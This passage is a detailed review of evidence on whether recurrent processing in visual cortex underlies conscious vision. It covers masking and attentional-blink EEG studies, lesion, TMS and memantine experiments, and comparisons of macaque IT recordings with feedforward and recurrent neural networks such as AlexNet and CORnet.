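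In *Perceptual integration without conscious access*, Fahrenfort, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) tested this with Kanizsa figures and with control figures that had similar elements but did not produce the illusion. Eleven people watched two black figures in a stream of red distractors and reported whether each contained an illusory surface. The second figure appeared either 300 ms after the first, within the attentional blink, or at least 600 ms after it. On half of the trials, a strong mask followed the second figure.

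A classifier learned to tell Kanizsa figures from controls using EEG from a separate task. It was most accurate about 264 ms after a figure appeared, with signals from the back of the head. Across 12 pairs of figures, its accuracy accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in how well participants told the first target's illusory figure from its control.

For the second target, masking sharply reduced both the participants' accuracy and the classifier's. The blink reduced the participants' accuracy but had no significant effect on the classifier's accuracy at 264 ms. A later signal, at about 406 ms, varied with the participants' answers under both conditions. The researchers interpret the earlier peak as the brain putting the figure together and the later one as conscious access to the result.

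Fahrenfort and colleagues tested whether the mask had wiped out every response to the figure by also training classifiers to tell high-contrast figures from low-contrast ones. At about 90 ms, these classifiers succeeded with or without a mask, while the mask reduced detection of the illusory surface to chance. The mask had also hurt performance far more than the attentional blink had, which could have skewed the comparison between them. In a follow-up with six people, the researchers weakened the mask until it impaired performance about as much as the blink did, and the classifier's accuracy still fell.

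Fahrenfort and colleagues wrote in a later version of the paper that an unreported object can have a neural signature indistinguishable from that of a consciously accessed one. A sample of eleven people is too small to support that claim, because a real effect could have gone undetected.

In *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing during perceptual integration*, Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) report a partial effect from a larger experiment. They tested 29 people with figures that varied in three ways, and scored their classifiers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

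| What the classifier detected | Time of best accuracy | Effect of a strong mask | Effect of the blink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local contrast | 86 ms | fell by 0.012 | none |
| Alignment of separate lines | 242 ms | fell by 0.026, to chance | none |
| Illusory triangle | 273 ms | fell by 0.123, to chance | fell, but stayed well above chance |

*Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms despite equal task performance* (2025) describes a stricter comparison that matched the mask and the blink for accuracy and for how well people judged their own accuracy. The mask still impaired the triangle signal much more than the blink did at 200 to 250 ms, but the two impaired it similarly at 375 to 475 ms. When the researchers separated the illusion from the alignment of lines, the mask abolished the illusion signal and the blink had no effect on it.

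These results support a difference between failing to build a percept and failing to report one, but they do not settle which failure makes a person unconscious of the triangle. *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* points out that someone who misses an unattended object could see it by attending to it, but can do nothing to see a well-masked one. Lamme therefore treats the attentional blink as a failure to access something the person sees. But Dehaene's "preconscious" category also fits these facts, since it consists of information that attention could make conscious.

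### Tracing the late signal to its source

The timing of the late V1 signal is not enough to show that it is feedback. According to *Integration*, feedback fibres carry signals at about 3.5 metres per second, as fast as feedforward fibres, while the lateral fibres within V1 are about ten times slower. At those speeds, a signal would take about 6 ms to travel 20 mm along feedback fibres and nearly 60 ms along lateral ones. The figure-ground signal appears some 50 ms after V1's first response, so slow lateral connections would explain its timing at least as well as feedback would.

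Lamme, Supèr and Spekreijse removed a belt of cortex around V1 and V2 in a monkey, including parts of V4 and the motion area V5 (MT). Before the operation, V1 activity rose first along the edge of a textured square and then across its interior. Afterwards, the edge signal remained but the interior signal was gone. Lateral connections in V1, or loops between V1 and V2, can apparently detect the edge, but marking the whole surface as a figure depends on later areas.

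Less drastic interventions gave mixed results. Silencing part of V2 with a drug had no effect on contextual signals in V1 over short and medium distances. Cooling V5 changed figure-ground signals in V1, V2 and V3, but it affected the early part of the response, and the stimuli relied more on contrast than on long-range grouping. Feedback can evidently act early, and some late effects may not depend on it.

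The lesion shows where one signal comes from, but it does not settle whether the animal needs that signal to see the square, because the operation also removed areas that might contribute to seeing in other ways.

### Magnetic pulses at different times

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) can briefly disturb human cortex without surgery. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which induces a current in the tissue below. A pulse over visual cortex can stop people from seeing a picture or make them see flashes of light called phosphenes.

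In *Fast Backprojections from the Motion to the Primary Visual Area Necessary for Visual Awareness* (2001), Pascual-Leone and Walsh used TMS to time signals returning from V5 to V1. They concluded that this feedback acts early and that awareness of motion depends on it. Estimates of the delay between the two areas range from 5 to 45 ms.

Related evidence comes from GY, a patient who had lost almost all of the left V1 and was blind in nearly all of the right visual field. *Awareness in primary visual cortex*, a review by Silvanto and Campana, describes how Cowey and Walsh stimulated the surviving visual areas on each side. GY saw phosphenes when they stimulated the intact hemisphere, but not when they stimulated the areas beyond V1 in the damaged one. Activity in later areas seems not to have been enough to produce phosphenes without V1.

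The GY result comes from one patient, whose injury may also have changed the surviving areas. Both findings support a stricter theory than Lamme's current one, which no longer requires feedback to reach V1. If loops among later areas can suffice for awareness, GY's missing phosphenes need another explanation.

A magnetic pulse over V1 about 100 ms after a picture appears is particularly effective at keeping people from seeing it. The first wave of feedforward activity has reached V1 well before then, so researchers have often inferred that the pulse disrupts recurrent processing. Allen, Viola and colleagues (2020) tested this idea directly, with preregistered hypotheses, in *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness*.

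Fifty people completed 1,920 trials each. On half of the trials, an arrow appeared for 20 ms in flickering noise. Participants said whether they had seen the arrow, whether they had seen anything at all, and which way it pointed, guessing if necessary. Unconscious vision was measured by correct guesses on trials where participants denied seeing the arrow or anything else. Every trial had a pulse at 110 ms, either real or sham. Most trials had a second pulse, either at 30 or 70 ms to disturb the feedforward sweep, or at 150 or 190 ms to disturb later processing.

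The pulse at 110 ms, given alone, lowered conscious detection. People who denied seeing anything still got the arrow's direction right 65 per cent of the time. Adding an early pulse harmed these guesses more than adding a late one, as Lamme's theory would suggest, though the evidence was weak except in the comparison between the earliest and latest pulses. But there was strong evidence that early pulses also harmed conscious detection more than late ones did. Late pulses mainly made people readier to say they had seen something, whatever was on the screen. Allen and colleagues suggest that early activity may support perception and later activity the decision to report it.

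They also expect Lamme to reply that later processing depends on the feedforward sweep, so a disturbance at 30 ms will affect everything after it. They answer that the distinction between activity that merely enables consciousness and activity that constitutes it is difficult to maintain.

The reply seems right about this experiment, whatever one thinks of the distinction. Damage to the input should impair conscious vision on almost any theory. The pulse at 110 ms had also disturbed recurrent processing in every condition, so a later pulse had less left to disrupt. The study still counts against a simple scheme in which early pulses affect only unconscious vision and late pulses affect only conscious vision. To challenge the claim that conscious vision requires recurrence, experimenters would have to leave the first wave intact, block the returning signals and find that people still see normally.

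### Drugs that block NMDA receptors

Drugs might come closer to that experiment, because feedforward and recurrent connections appear to rely on different receptors. Cortical neurons excite one another mainly with glutamate, which acts on fast AMPA receptors and slower NMDA receptors. NMDA receptors are common at recurrent connections, and their effect takes about 100 ms to fade.

As Noorman and colleagues describe, blocking AMPA receptors in macaque V1 weakened the first wave of activity, while blocking NMDA receptors disrupted the late figure-ground signal. Two NMDA blockers had opposite effects on the neurons' overall activity, yet both reduced the difference between responses to figure and ground, so a general loss of excitability is unlikely to explain the disruption.

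The NMDA blocker ketamine has impaired people's ability to tell textures apart and distorted the representation of objects in early visual cortex. But ketamine also causes sedation and a feeling of detachment, and it acts on several other transmitter systems, so Noorman and colleagues chose memantine, a milder NMDA blocker. Their 29 participants took 20 mg on one day and a placebo on another, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. The researchers expected memantine to weaken the signal for the illusory triangle and leave the contrast signal unchanged.

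Memantine did affect the triangle signal selectively, but it strengthened the signal. A second experiment, with 27 new participants, gave the same result. In both experiments, the increase was significant only when people attended to an unmasked triangle, although the statistical tests did not establish that the effect depended on attention.

Memantine strengthened a recurrent signal even though it blocks receptors at recurrent connections. Noorman and colleagues speculate that the drug acts partly on inhibitory cells and so raises levels of acetylcholine, which can make visual neurons fire more strongly and more consistently. This would reconcile the result with the monkey studies, but the result gives little support to a theory that could also have accommodated a weaker signal.

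The participants also didn't see any better on memantine. Some improvement might be expected if the strength of the recurrent signal determined how well people see, but the test had almost no room to detect an improvement, because the signal improved under conditions in which participants already performed close to the maximum.

### Recurrent activity without awareness

Most of the experiments so far test whether seeing disappears when recurrent signals do. The possibility that those signals occur without seeing is a harder problem for Lamme, who holds that recurrence in visual cortex may be sufficient for consciousness. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?*, the 2010 reply to Lamme, relies partly on perceptual suppression, in which a strong picture shown to one eye hides a different picture shown to the other.

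Some neural effects of such suppression also occur in anaesthetised animals. Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex of Anesthetized and Awake Macaques*, found a small change in V1 activity during suppression in both states. *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* reports that conflicting pictures in the two eyes also strongly suppressed responses in anaesthetised mice, across 127 cells. Researchers had once linked changes of this kind directly to conscious perception. In an awake animal, the suppressed response and the missing percept would occur together, so only the anaesthetised recordings show that the suppressed response can occur without consciousness.

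Lamme could answer that competition between the eyes involves short-range interactions, which he already accepts can occur unconsciously. Long-range grouping is a better test, but the evidence on it conflicts. Wang, Weng and He (2012), in *Perceptual Grouping without Awareness*, showed Kanizsa triangles to one eye and hid them from awareness by showing changing patterns to the other. The triangles reached awareness sooner than arrangements of the same disks that formed no triangle, which suggests that the brain had grouped the disks while they were invisible.

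Breakthrough time is an indirect measure, however, because a triangle might be easier to recognise as soon as a fragment becomes visible, which would also speed up responses. Banica and Schwarzkopf (2016), in *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context*, tested the illusion itself by masking the disks and asking people to judge the orientation of the illusory contour. In another experiment, they checked whether the contour helped people locate a target, as it does when the disks are visible. People showed no sign of perceiving the contour when they were unaware of the disks. This favours Lamme's view, at least for long-range grouping under a mask.

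Another objection comes from long-lasting postdiction, in which an event more than 300 ms after a stimulus changes how people consciously perceive that stimulus. Recurrent processing in visual cortex should be well under way by then, so if the percept is still undecided, the earlier recurrence was not enough to determine it. A defender of Lamme can reply that people have one experience and then another, which replaces the first in memory. People's reports cannot distinguish between these accounts, because people give them after both the stimulus and the later event.

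The same problem affects any attempt to prove sufficiency. Researchers can show that recurrent activity continues when a person reports nothing, as in the attentional blink, but they can't use the missing report to establish whether the person had an experience. *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* concedes that necessity and sufficiency are hard to establish and that most of the evidence is correlational. The lesion, stimulation and drug studies add causal evidence, but mainly about where the late signals come from and whether vision needs V1 at a particular moment.

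The argument about feedforward networks does not depend on sufficiency, and masking experiments support its premise that early activity can occur without seeing. But much of the detailed evidence concerns V1 responses to the tilt of lines or human EEG responses to contrast, whereas the networks are scored on how well they predict IT responses to hundreds of photographs. A mask could change the detailed pattern of activity across IT neurons, which the networks predict, even if IT still signaled that a face was present. The awareness experiments described here did not measure that pattern.

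## Recordings from inferior temporal cortex compared with feedforward networks

The main evidence that feedforward networks match the early IT response better than the late one comes from Kar et al. (2019). They asked whether recognising an object at a glance requires recurrence. Monkeys and people can do this within a single fixation of about 200 ms, and some researchers had argued that recurrent processing is too slow to help and matters more for learning.

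### Images that monkeys recognise and AlexNet does not

Kar et al. reasoned that if recurrence helps, primates should outperform a feedforward network on some images. They used 1,320 images without predicting which ones would show this advantage. There were 132 images for each of ten objects: bear, elephant, face, apple, car, dog, chair, plane, bird and zebra. Most were grey computer renderings of an object at a random size, position and angle against an unrelated background, and 200 were photographs. In some images the object was blurred, deformed or partly hidden.

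On each trial, a monkey fixated a dot, then saw a picture for 100 ms and a blank screen for 100 ms. Two objects then appeared, and the monkey looked at the one it had just seen. Two monkeys did this task, and 88 people did an online version. The network was AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network from 2012. Kar et al. trained a simple classifier to make the same choices using the features in AlexNet's second-to-last layer.

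They scored every image with d′, which separates real discrimination from a habit of favouring one answer:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is choosing the bear when the picture showed a bear, and a false alarm is choosing the bear when the picture showed something else. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. Suppose the monkeys and the network both have a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent. With a hit rate of 93 per cent, the monkeys would score 2.5, and with a hit rate of 50 per cent, the network would score 1.0.

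That gap had to be at least 1.5 for a challenge image, while the two scores for a control image could differ by at most 0.4. This gave 266 challenge images and 149 control images, and Kar et al. could not see any property that distinguished the two groups. Monkeys took about 12 ms longer to respond to the challenge images, and people took about 25 ms longer.

### When the object can be read from IT

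Kar et al. recorded spikes at 424 sites in the IT cortex of the two monkeys and counted them in 10 ms bins. For each bin, they trained ten linear classifiers, one per object. Each classifier computes a weighted sum of the 424 counts, and the researchers tested it only on images it had not been trained on.

They then simulated the monkey's choice by converting the ten sums for each image into probabilities that add up to one. If a picture of a bear gets a probability of 0.6 for "bear" and 0.2 for "dog", the simulated monkey picks the bear over the dog with a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. They averaged this probability over the nine possible wrong answers to get a hit rate, then used it to calculate a d′ for that image in that bin. The object solution time is when this d′ comes within the margin of error of the monkeys' d′ for the same image.

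IT activity reached the monkeys' accuracy for about 91 per cent of the challenge images and 97 per cent of the control images. The median solution time was 145 ms for challenge images and 115 ms for control images. The researchers had matched the two groups of images on the monkeys' accuracy, so a higher target for the challenge images does not explain the 30 ms lag. The lag remained when they used only half of the recording sites.

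A solution time depends on the decoder. It is the time at which a weighted sum over these 424 sites becomes accurate enough, but the rest of the monkey's brain may use IT activity differently. The task also did not measure awareness, so a solution time does not show when the monkey starts to see the object.

### Ruling out simpler causes of the delay

The late solutions do not seem to result from signals about the challenge images arriving late. IT neurons began responding to the challenge and control images at almost the same time, with a median difference of 0.17 ms, and 151 sites in V4 showed no difference in latency either. An image's response latency in IT was also unrelated to its solution time. The challenge images did not evoke weaker responses, and around 150 ms after they appeared, they evoked about 17 per cent more firing than the control images, which Kar et al. think could be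 due to the arrival of recurrent input.

Low-level properties of the images did not explain the lag. Contrast was not significantly correlated with solution time, and when Kar et al. equalised the brightness, contrast and fineness of detail across 118 images from each group and recorded again, a lag of about 24 ms remained. Among properties such as clutter, blur and object size, some did affect solution time, but challenge images still took about 30 ms longer than control images at every level of clutter, blur or size that the researchers checked.

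The monkeys' task could also have caused the delay, because IT activity can include decision-related signals. Okazawa (2026) reports that part of anterior IT accumulates evidence during a task, and does so no later than a decision-related area in parietal cortex. To control for this, Kar et al. also recorded while the monkeys watched a stream of pictures without making a choice. The lag was about 28 ms, and solution times for individual images correlated at 0.76 with those from the task.

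The two monkeys had practised recognising these objects, so Kar et al. also analysed older recordings from 168 sites in two untrained animals, which had been shown 640 of the same images. Decoding was slightly less accurate overall, and the lag was about 34 ms, compared with 30 ms in matched recordings from the trained monkeys. IT evidently does this extra processing automatically, which is consistent with Lamme's view that seeing does not depend on decision or report.

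### The fit to AlexNet over time

AlexNet's features predicted 44.3 per cent of the explainable variance in IT between 90 and 110 ms, but less than 20 per cent between 150 and 200 ms. The regression used new weights in every time bin, so a change in the IT response would not by itself have produced a low score. If AlexNet's features had contained the right information, the regression could have combined them differently for the early and late patterns.

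Noise probably doesn't explain the fall, because the measure corrects for it and the late responses were still fairly reliable. Maier and colleagues warn that such corrections can inflate scores, but that would, if anything, suggest that the late score is too high. The fall is also much larger than the shift of about eight points that can result from rewriting a network's weights without changing its function.

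The choice of images is a more serious problem. In each time bin, Kar et al. scored the network only on images whose solution time had not yet passed. By 150 ms most of the control images had dropped out, and AlexNet's features could not classify a large share of the images that remained. If those features do not separate bears from dogs in certain pictures, they are unlikely to predict a neural response that does. Some of the decline may therefore reflect harder images rather than later activity. Kar et al. also scored the challenge and control images separately, but the cleanest test of timing would use the same images in every time bin.

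The IT response changes over time, regardless of the network's score. When Kar et al. trained a decoder on activity from 110 to 120 ms and tested it on activity after 140 ms, it lost more than half its accuracy. The later activity still indicates which object is in view, but with a different pattern across the sites.

### Deeper networks and CORnet

A network without loops can also do more processing by having more layers. Kar et al. compared three networks of about AlexNet's depth with four that have more than 20 layers: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The deeper networks explained 5.8 percentage points more of the late response, from 150 to 250 ms. They also recognised many of the images that AlexNet had misclassified, which reduced the number of challenge images from 266 to between about 80 and 120. The remaining challenge images had even longer solution times in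 IT.

The gain of 5.8 points was consistent across the recording sites, but it is small. Changing only a network's weights can shift its Brain-Score result by more, although that test uses other images and recordings, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The late window is also flawed because it includes responses to the picture's disappearance. The pictures disappeared after 100 ms and IT lags the screen by about 90 ms, so these responses begin at about 190 ms. No network in the comparison received the disappearance as input.

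CORnet is a recurrent network with four stages named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. Each stage feeds its output back into itself over several time steps, which Kar et al. call passes. CORnet predicted the late responses better than the three shallower feedforward networks did. Its first two passes fitted the early IT response better than its third and fourth did, while the reverse was true for the late response. This crossover is better evidence for recurrence than the overall score, because a feedforward network with a single set of features can't produce one. But CORnet's loops lie within each stage, like lateral connections. No signal returns from its IT stage to its V1 stage, so its success does not indicate that the late response depends on feedback between areas.

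Kar et al. suggest that the extra layers in very deep networks partly imitate what the brain does with loops. If they are right, a model can fit late IT responses well without being recurrent, and a network may fit them poorly only because it has too few layers.

### Masking the challenge images

In a behavioural test, Kar et al. showed each picture for between 34 and 267 ms, followed immediately by a mask, a scrambled pattern shown for half a second. If recognising the challenge images requires later activity, a mask that cuts this activity short should impair recognition of them more than of the other images.

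When images were shown for 67 ms, the monkeys' d′ was 0.81 lower for challenge images than for control images. Their d′ also differed between the two sets of images at the other short durations, but not at 267 ms, by which time IT would have finished processing nearly all of the images.

This result does not depend on networks or regressions, but it does depend on how masks work, which is uncertain. A mask should disrupt any process that takes longer, whether it involves loops or a slower one-way route.

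It also complicates Lamme's list of visual functions. He says categorisation survives masking, but much of his evidence comes from easily recognised images, such as digits and faces. Naming the object in a challenge image seems to require activity that a mask can disrupt. If that activity is recurrent, the brain sometimes needs recurrence for the same task that feedforward networks perform, and the division between unconscious categorisation and conscious integration is less clear than the theory suggests.

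### Why the delay suggests recurrence, and what else might cause it

Kar et al. call recurrence the most parsimonious explanation of their results. Successive areas of the ventral stream respond about 10 to 15 ms apart, so an extra 30 ms is enough for at least two more stages of processing. Since signals about both groups of images reach IT at the same time, those stages must come after IT has begun to respond. The images with late solutions are the ones a feedforward network finds difficult. The gap between the monkeys and AlexNet predicted an image's solution time (a correlation of 0.44) better than clutter, blur or any other property the researchers measured.

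The recordings don't show where the loops are. Signals could travel from inferior temporal cortex (IT) back to V4, V2 or V1 and return, circulate within IT, or come from prefrontal cortex, perirhinal cortex or structures below the cortex. *Modeling Dynamic Computations in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream* (Dunnhofer, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) also lists the hippocampus and amygdala as influences on late visual activity, and notes that silencing part of prefrontal cortex weakens late IT responses.

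Equal response onsets rule out a delay in the first signals to reach IT, but not the slower feedforward pathways that Lamme acknowledges could mimic feedback. The motion areas, for example, also send input to the ventral stream, and the activity it produces could be late, informative and badly predicted by AlexNet.

Changes inside single neurons are another possible explanation. An IT neuron's firing typically rises, drops and settles at a lower level. Fatigue could produce this drop, because a neuron responds less to the same input after firing strongly. If some neurons tire faster than others, the pattern across the population changes without any recurrent signal. Dinh, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent network contributions to visual response dynamics in macaque IT*, tested this by making a small patch of IT sensitive to light and driving its neurons directly with 200 ms pulses.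 They fitted a network with a built-in fatigue mechanism to each neuron's response to pictures, then checked whether the same settings predicted its response to light. The settings predicted the response to weak pulses but not to strong ones, so fatigue alone is not enough and other neurons must contribute. The work is a conference abstract about the overall rise and fall of firing, so it does not show what produces the information about objects in late activity.

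In *Response dynamics in macaque ventral stream recapitulate the visual hierarchy*, Xiao, Vinken and Livingstone (2025) looked for the images that drive IT neurons most strongly at different moments in the response. Early in the response, neurons preferred simpler images, and later they preferred images made up of more parts. The response also became sparser, meaning fewer neurons responded strongly to a given image. The researchers suggest that both changes could come from a standard cortical circuit that pools its inputs and lets neighbouring neurons inhibit one another, which is a very local form of recurrence.

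Late activity might also signal something other than a better description of the object. Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo, in *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*, recorded from three successive face-processing regions of IT. About 30 ms after the first response, neurons in the intermediate region reduced their firing to face parts in a typical arrangement. This fits a model in which neurons signal mismatches between one processing stage's predictions and another's output. A typical face produces little error once the later stages have recognised it. A network trained to name objects does not need such error signals, so it would predict them badly however many layers it had.

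Face-selective neurons show the most abrupt change. Doris Tsao, Yuelin Shi and colleagues recorded from these neurons in three macaques viewing thousands of pictures of faces and other objects. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) reports that the cells first responded to general features that many objects share, such as roundness. After about 100 ms, they became tuned to features that differ between faces, such as the distance between the eyes. According to *The Brain's Second Look*, a Caltech thesis, the change took place within 20 ms and reversed some of the cells' earlier preferences. It happened only for faces.

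Tsao's early findings suggest that circuits within IT cause the switch, rather than signals from later areas, though The Transmitter quotes her as saying the evidence is not yet conclusive. Shi interprets the switch as a move from detecting a face to telling faces apart. Johannes Fahrenfort, whose work on masked Kanizsa figures supports Lamme's theory, suggests that it might instead be a change in perceptual organisation or in conscious experience. The recordings don't show which interpretation is right because the monkeys did not report what they saw. Tsao's group plans to train monkeys to do so, and predicts that the switch will also occur when an animal mistakes an object such as burnt toast for a face. That result would connect late IT activity to what the animal sees, which the comparisons with networks have not done.

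AlexNet was trained to sort photographs into a fixed list of categories, so it may lack features that the brain uses rather than a process such as recurrence. Jozwik and colleagues (2023) compared networks with human magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. Labels that people readily give objects and their parts, such as "eye", "wheel" and "face", explained part of the changing response that the networks did not explain. These labels contain no loops or dynamics, so if adding such features improves a model's predictions, part of the shortfall comes from what the network has learned. Better training could then reduce it without any change in wiring.

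### Two phases within the first wave

The explanations so far concern what happens after the early IT response, which is assumed to be a single feedforward wave. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*. They recorded simultaneously from V1, V4 and IT in two macaques that passively viewed 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. Their main analyses use local field potentials, which are slow voltage changes that reflect many neurons around an electrode and include the signals those neurons receive.

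To find out when V4 passes new information to IT, they predicted IT activity at a given moment in two ways. One model used only the activity at the same IT electrodes a little earlier:

IT(t) ≈ W × IT(t − d)

The other also used V4 activity from that earlier time:

IT(t) ≈ W₁ × IT(t − d) + W₂ × V4(t − d)

Here t is the time since the picture appeared, d is the delay, and each W is a table of regression weights. If the second model predicts better, V4 held information that was not yet present in IT. Anthes and colleagues fitted both models for t up to 300 ms and d from 2 to 80 ms.

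Using V4 activity to predict IT activity gave two peaks of improvement, whereas a single wave passing from V4 to IT should produce one. V4 activity at 46 ms predicted IT activity at about 74 ms, and V4 activity at 80 ms predicted IT activity at about 120 ms. Both peaks fall within the period that researchers usually average over and call feedforward.

The two phases also differed in their weights from V4 to IT and in which pairs of images produced similar predicted IT activity. Anthes and colleagues compared the predictions with the layers of ResNet18, a feedforward network trained to classify photographs. The first phase was most similar to the early layers, which respond to simple patterns, and the second phase to the late layers, whose responses correspond more closely to object categories. Xiao and colleagues found the same order in their own IT recordings, where the match with early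 layers came sooner and faded faster than the match with deeper layers.

This is compatible with Kar et al.'s finding that the fit of a late AlexNet layer fell with time. Anthes and colleagues asked which layer fits best at a given moment, and the best layer may still fit poorly. Also, most of the change they describe was over by about 150 ms, when Kar et al.'s late window begins.

### Reading the category from the time course

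Anthes and colleagues then tested whether the changes over time carry information that an average discards. They trained decoders to name each picture's category from IT activity. With 100 categories, guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time. Some of the decoders were small recurrent networks that received the activity step by step.

| Decoder | IT activity it received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
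| Linear | best single 10 ms bin | 23.5% |
| Linear | average from 70 to 170 ms | 24.6% |
| Recurrent | the same average, repeated at each step | 25.4% |
| Recurrent | 20 bins from 50 to 240 ms, shuffled during training | 30% |
| Recurrent | 20 bins from 50 to 240 ms, in order | 42.5% |

The recurrent decoder does no better than the linear one when both receive the average, so its complexity does not explain the jump to 42.5 per cent. But the comparison with the average is not quite fair, because the time course runs to 240 ms and the average stops at 170 ms. Some of the best decoder's advantage may come from information that arrives after 170 ms, not from the order of events before then.

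The shuffled version comes closer to isolating order because it used the same 20 bins. But its decoder was trained on scrambled sequences and tested on intact ones, and this mismatch could have lowered its score. One can safely conclude only that the time course carries a good deal of category information that a 100 ms average loses.

This differs from the older studies that DiCarlo and colleagues reviewed, in which dividing the response into short windows added little. The use of field potentials may partly explain the difference. When Anthes and colleagues repeated the decoding with a measure of spiking, the average did better than the best single bin, though the full time course still did better than the average. They also tested whether the recurrent decoder's advantage came only from some parts of IT responding sooner than others, and found that the advantage remained when they decoded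 from one small patch of IT at a time.

### What "early" and "feedforward" still have in common

The argument about feedforward networks treats the early IT response as the feedforward sweep. The second phase that Anthes and colleagues found makes this assumption harder to defend. It reaches IT at about 120 ms, near the median solution time of 115 ms for control images, so easy images may be solved during the second phase rather than when the first signals arrive. Kar et al.'s best window for AlexNet, 90 to 110 ms, falls around the transition between the two phases. The studies used different monkeys, pictures and types of signal, so their times can't be compared exactly, but the window in which a feedforward network fits best is unlikely to contain only the first signals through the system.

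The signal V4 sends at 80 ms might still be strictly feedforward, if it comes from slower fibres that run in parallel with the fast ones. Or it might result from recurrence, since the 34 ms between the two phases in V4 leaves time for lateral interactions and for signals to travel to a neighbouring area and back. Anthes and colleagues think recurrence is the likely source of the changing activity, but their models are correlational. They show when V4 activity predicts IT activity, but can't show what caused the activity in V4 or whether IT uses it.

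If the second phase is recurrent, the late layers of feedforward networks already resemble activity shaped by recurrent loops. Kar et al.'s finding that AlexNet fits IT better before about 120 ms than after 150 ms would still hold, but it would no longer follow that the network matches activity free of recurrence. The claim that the activity it matches is unconscious would have to rest on the awareness experiments alone. Unconscious loops of this kind could be compatible with Lamme's theory, but they would make his "missing ingredient" problem more pressing.

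The late window is just as hard to match to a stage in Lamme's latest account. Inferior temporal cortex solves the median challenge image at 145 ms, but he has local recurrence beginning at 200 ms. Either his figure is too late for monkeys looking at photographs, or the extra processing these images need comes before the recurrence he associates with seeing.

### Whether current models still fit the early response better

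The deepest feedforward networks that Kar et al. tested date from 2015 to 2017, and much stronger vision models have appeared since. Many are transformers, which divide an image into patches and update each patch's representation at every layer using information from all the others. Signals in a standard vision transformer still run only from input to output, so it is a feedforward network.

The closest recent comparison uses human EEG instead of recordings from IT. In *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), the deep layers of convolutional networks matched the EEG much less well later in the response, regardless of how the networks were trained. The match declined less for transformers such as DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, especially when the researchers kept the features of each patch separate. If the same is true in IT, a poor late fit is partly a weakness of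 convolutional networks, and a feedforward model can avoid some of it.

A flatter curve does not always mean a better fit. The study also compared two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The transformer version's correlation peaked at 0.476 and the convolutional version's at 0.659. The transformer's match was stronger later in the response, but it had started from a lower level. Scalp voltages also combine signals from many brain areas, so the late match might not come from the ventral stream.

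Newer models are not always closer to the ventral stream overall either. Diaz (2025) used plain RSA to compare several of them, including DINOv2, with ventral stream responses to 72 inanimate objects, and none did better than AlexNet. The method may partly explain this, since the tests on which newer models do well usually reweight a network's features.

Dunnhofer and colleagues found in *Better, But Not Sufficient* that feedforward models predicted IT responses at 90 to 180 ms much better than responses at 480 to 570 ms. However, the monkeys watched 300 ms videos, so the input kept changing and the late window began well after the clip ended. The study therefore doesn't show how well the strongest current models would predict IT responses to a still photograph between 150 and 200 ms.

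The *Triple-N Dataset*, made public in April 2026, contains the time course of responses from more than 30,000 visually responsive units in five macaques that viewed the same 1,000 natural images. Researchers could use it to score a transformer, a deep convolutional network and AlexNet on the same images in every time bin, which would also keep harder images from being concentrated in the late bins.

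## Recurrent and video-trained models tested on later responses

If the late response of inferior temporal cortex (IT) comes from recurrent connections, a recurrent network should predict it better than a feedforward network does. Several groups reported this advantage in 2018 and 2019 for recurrent networks they had built, but tests with moving images in 2026 did not find it. Much of the difference between these results comes from how each group made its networks' responses vary over time and which models it compared them with.

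### How a network gets loops

To make a layer of a convolutional network recurrent, a designer adds filters that read the layer's own previous output (lateral connections), filters that read the previous output of the layer above (feedback connections), or both. Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, used both kinds. In simplified notation, their network updates each layer as follows:

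H(t, n) = [B ∗ H(t − 1, n − 1) + L ∗ H(t − 1, n) + T ∗ H(t − 1, n + 1) + b]₊

H(t, n) is the activity of layer n at time step t, and layer 0 is the image. B, L and T are the bottom-up, lateral and top-down filters, and ∗ applies a filter across a layer's maps. The constant b shifts a unit's threshold, and the bracket with the plus sign sets negative results to zero. Without L and T, the equation describes a feedforward layer.

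Suppose the image stays the same and a unit receives a steady input of 1.0 from the layer below. At first it has no other input, so its output is 1.0. By the next step, a neighbour's output has reached 0.8, and a lateral weight of −0.5 subtracts 0.4, leaving 0.6. One step later, a unit in the layer above has reached 0.5, and a feedback weight of 0.6 adds 0.3, raising the output to 0.9.

The designer also has to decide how much time a step represents. In many recurrent networks, a signal crosses every layer within one step, so feedback is available almost at once. Kietzmann and colleagues let the signal cross one layer per step and set the step to 10 ms, roughly the delay between neighbouring visual areas. In their model, the image reaches layer 1 at step 1 and layer 2 at step 2. Feedback from layer 2 first affects layer 1 at step 3, 20 ms after layer 1 began to respond.

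As a control, researchers can train a copy of the network that runs for only as many steps as it takes to use every connection once. Both versions have the same number of weights, so if the one that runs longer does better, the extra processing time must be the reason.

### Loops in place of layers

Adding recurrent connections does not automatically improve a network. Nayebi, Bear and colleagues (2018), in *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System*, added two standard kinds of recurrent unit to a six-layer network similar to AlexNet and trained it to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose slightly, but copies of the network that ran for only a short time did about as well, so the gain came from having more weights. Adding ordinary feedforward layers or filters improved accuracy more, with fewer weights.

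The researchers suspected that the standard units lacked a combination of gating and bypassing. In gating, a unit's current state controls how much new input gets through. In bypassing, input passes on unaltered at the first step, so the network starts out behaving like a feedforward one. Units with both properties raised accuracy substantially, including when compared with the short-running copy.

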